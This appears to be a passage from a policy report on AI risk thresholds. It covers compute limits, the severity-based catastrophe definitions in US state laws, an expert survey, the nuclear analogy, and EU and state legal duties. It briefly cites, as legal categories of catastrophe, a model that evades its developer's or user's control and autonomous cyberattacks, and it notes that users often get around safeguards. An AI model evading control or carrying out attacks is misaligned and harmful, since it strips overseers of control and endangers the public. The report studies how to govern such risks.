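A fixed limit goes out of date, though. If reaching the same ability takes a third as much computing each year as the year before, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the European line as well. A limit on training computing also leaves out the tokens a model uses when it runs, which made a large difference on the cyber ranges.

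Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts mostly agreed that computing power should not be the only basis for calling a risk unacceptable (average 1.20). They agreed less strongly with using it to choose models for closer examination (0.68). Respondents from private companies leaned slightly against that use (−0.17), while everyone else averaged 0.79.

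The computing thresholds are defensible for this modest purpose. A body that wanted to ban every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need a much better reason for choosing that number.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York definitions as identical.

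Legislators chose these figures to separate disasters from ordinary harm, and a different legislature could reasonably have chosen 20 deaths or 200. Scientific evidence could not have settled the choice, much as it cannot settle what cancer risk a regulator should accept.

But a risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, and the definition fixes only the severity. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no minimum probability. An incident that would kill 60 people adds 0.6 expected deaths a year if its annual chance is one in 100, and 0.00006 if its annual chance is one in a million. One developer could treat both risks as material and another only the larger one, and the definition wouldn't settle which developer was right.

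It does settle part of an older dispute about baselines. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that anyone can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous information by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot already provides it.

### Whether the measured parts add up to a link

No area of AI risk has a measured relation between exposure and harm for a complete route from a model to its victims, but researchers have measured parts of such routes. They have measured how far models get through a simulated network with a given number of tokens, how often novices finish laboratory tasks with and without AI, and what ransomware costs its victims. Aviation engineers also measure parts and then multiply the results, so it is fair to ask why AI modellers can't do the same.

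The engineers have a measurement for every part that matters, but nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack. If an estimate of that number could be wrong by a factor of 100, the answer could be wrong by more than that, even if the other parts of the calculation are accurate to within 10%. A test also has to resemble the conditions in which the harm would occur, but the cyber ranges have no human defenders.

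The parts support comparisons between models. If the same people would attack in the same way with either of two models, the unknown number of attempts cancels out, as the unknown error rate did in Gryphon's laboratory assessment. A body could then say that one model doubles the chance of a successful attack compared with another, but it would need to know the rough size of the original risk to judge whether the doubling was acceptable.

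This matters more in some fields than in others. At a discussion of thresholds during the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, some participants warned against applying one standard of evidence everywhere, since cybercrime is an established problem and autonomous AI is a newer one. The sceptic's claim is weakest for cybercrime, where losses are already recorded, and strongest for loss of control.

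### The nuclear analogy

The same meeting brought together people from AI companies, research groups and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's account, participants said similar numerical thresholds would be hard to set for AI because AI systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and one system has a huge range of uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

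The reply answers the complaint about novelty well. Nuclear regulators set limits without waiting for a long record of accidents, and they still disagree about the right number. Behrens and Özcan note that US operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 a year, while the French limit is stricter. But engineers could test pumps and valves before any reactor had melted down, and because a reactor does one job, they could go through the ways it might fail. The harm from a general-purpose AI model depends on what millions of users want to do with it, and this difference from a reactor is more lasting than the model's novelty.

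Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute take a different lesson from nuclear safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that societies have already settled on risk thresholds for safety-critical and defence systems, and that AI companies and some AI safety groups have been replacing established safety methods with vaguer, weaker ones. They want AI systems in these fields to meet those thresholds. An expert body could then refuse a system because the developer lacked evidence that it was safe, without having to prove that it was dangerous.

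That works well for an AI system that controls a power station or helps to select military targets, because the operator can specify what it must do and count how often it fails. It helps less with a chatbot that a criminal might misuse, because a chatbot can do exactly what its user asked and still cause harm.

Company policies give their complaint some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Missing science can't explain all of this, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It may explain some of it, since that company would score 75% on governance but only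 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

### Deciding with poor estimates

If nobody can estimate the risk well, whoever sets the limit could ignore the estimates, use them cautiously or leave a margin for error. Each approach has supporters.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, on a tested theory of how the event would happen, or on personal judgement. For extinction by AI, forecasters have only judgement, and nobody can check their record on such events. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks.

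Their argument was about extinction, but it applies nearly as well to a guess at how many terrorists will try to make a virus. It applies less well to cybercrime, because a forecast of next year's ransom payments can later be checked against the actual payments.

Koessler and colleagues keep the estimates but wouldn't base any decision on them alone. A company that crossed a risk threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests. It could leave a capability threshold unchanged even if the estimated risk was too high, provided it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or the capability had large benefits. They suggest asking different specialists about different steps in an attack, so that no single person can control the overall estimate. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but a less honest one could dismiss whichever estimates were inconvenient, so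 somebody outside the company would have to review its reasons.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, prefer a margin of safety. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set at a "substantial" increase in risk so that developers stop before a "severe" one. For weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. A "substantial" increase has to be more than detectable, so that developers aren't penalised for running a sensitive test that finds a tiny effect. They also say some thresholds should ignore the model's safeguards, since users can often get around them.

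The margin serves the same purpose as a toxicologist's factor of 100, but it is harder to apply. For models that anyone can download and modify, Raman and colleagues suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert. That would be about 11% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where GPT-4o had already scored about 30% in 2024. Either a model that capable was far too dangerous to release for download, or the test is a poor guide to danger, and we can't tell which from the margin.

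They also leave open whether a developer should compare the threshold with a trial's average result or with the upper end of its uncertainty range. That choice can reverse the decision. Suppose a regulator forbids any model that doubles novices' chance of completing laboratory work. The models in Active Site's trial would pass on the average result but fail on the upper end of the range, a 2.62-fold increase. When the range includes the threshold, as it does here, Raman and colleagues would run a larger trial. That is right in principle, but a larger trial might take a year, and the developer would want to release the model in the meantime.

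### What the surveyed experts wanted

The experts who answered Schuett and colleagues agreed more about what a good threshold looks like than about how to find one.

| Statement | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| A lack of agreed threat models is a challenge | 1.06 |
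| Capability thresholds should come from threat models | 1.05 |
| Other industries' risk thresholds may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should come from trials of human uplift | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on other industries' thresholds | 0.61 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

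Respondents wanted capability thresholds to be based on threat models, and agreed almost as strongly that the field lacks agreed threat models. They were lukewarm about making thresholds numerical, and nearly a third were neutral. Few seem to have thought that a limit needs a number to be defensible.

Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part in the survey, and its questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea, since none asked whether to have them. The answers also predate the laboratory trial and the cyber range results. Experts who have seen a model take over a simulated network might now trust capability tests more, or be less confident that anyone can keep up with AI progress.

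Respondents strongly rejected leaving the decision to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

### Four things an expert body could issue

An expert body could issue at least four kinds of limit, and they require different amounts of knowledge. The sceptic treats them as one kind. The examples here are invented.

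| Output | Example | What the body needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | No model may add more than ten expected deaths a year | How ability turns into deaths, and how many deaths are acceptable |
| Provisional limit with an expiry date | Until 30 June, no public release of a model that more than doubles novices' success in a set trial | That the trial measures something relevant to harm, and how quickly the result will go out of date |
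| Trigger for safeguards | A model that completes a set cyber range must have extra safeguards | That the test detects the ability, and that the safeguards are worth their cost |
| Measurement protocol | Every developer must run the same test with the same token budget and report every attempt | How to make results comparable |

The sceptic is right about the numerical limit. Even with a good model of the harm, the body would have to decide what the number covers. US rocket launches once had a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, according to Koessler and colleagues. An AI body would have to decide whether biological and cyber attacks share a limit. It would also have to choose the period the limit covers, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a weapon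 that takes three years to build.

A body can set a provisional limit on weaker evidence because it promises to review the limit later. The expiry date should depend on how fast the models change. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so a limit based on one trial should probably last months rather than years. The body also has to say what happens when the limit expires. If the limit lapses, companies gain by delaying the next trial. If it stays in force, it can become permanent through neglect. EFSA's temporary limit for bisphenol A, for example, lasted eight years.

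A trigger needs no estimate of the total harm, only a judgement about whether the safeguards are likely to be worth having. Suppose they cost $50 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users, and would prevent half of the damage from a $10 billion attack:

$50 million ÷ (50% × $10 billion) = 1%

The safeguards pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is above 1% a year. Experts may disagree about whether the chance is 3% or 30% and still agree on the safeguards. If their estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%, they could not settle whether the safeguards were worth the cost. The full-completion rule for cyber ranges is a trigger of this kind, and it is defensible if the safeguards are cheap enough.

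A measurement protocol requires the least existing knowledge and would produce the most new knowledge. INWORKS was possible because employers had recorded nuclear workers' doses for decades before anyone pooled the records to estimate cancer risk. For AI, a protocol could fix the token budget, the number of attempts and the comparison group, and require developers to publish uncertainty ranges. Its weakness is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people are judged by it, a danger the surveyed experts also recognised (1.20). Keeping some tasks secret would help, as it would for cyber ranges, but would make the results harder for outsiders to check. A protocol alone also wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

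### What the laws require and who can set the line

The EU's rules come closest, of those now in place, to requiring the missing calculation. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers commit to analysing each systemic risk in five ways. They gather information about the risk that doesn't depend on the model, test the model, map out how the harm would occur, estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria they set themselves.

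The Code is a voluntary way to comply with duties under the AI Act, according to the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may influence what people elsewhere expect of AI developers. The Code's requirement for an estimate could be useful even if the first estimates are poor, because critics can challenge specific parts of a written calculation.

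The American state laws require less, and the duties described here do not include a numerical estimate of the risk. New York's law makes large developers publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework duties are copied from California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists similar duties in Illinois, where the thresholds are also those "used by developers".

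A developer that breaks its own framework in New York can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The penalty makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to word it vaguely. A broken promise to stop at a twofold uplift is easier to prove than a broken promise to act on "significant" uplift, because the company can dispute what "significant" means. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

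Illinois adds an outside check with a law signed on 6 July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded final passage, the yearly audits begin in 2028, and a developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes having thresholds and following the framework. An auditor could still approve a company that had kept to a threshold set much too high.

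None of these state laws appoints an expert body to choose the threshold. The office that New York is setting up within its Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law. New York's act also gives the state some rulemaking authority, but it leaves developers to define dangerous capability thresholds.

The European Commission has more power under the AI Act. It can change the 10²⁵ computing threshold. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a model, the Commission can also tell the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer for refusing. It can therefore overrule a developer's judgement about a particular model, even though the Code leaves the developer to write the general standard for acceptable risk.
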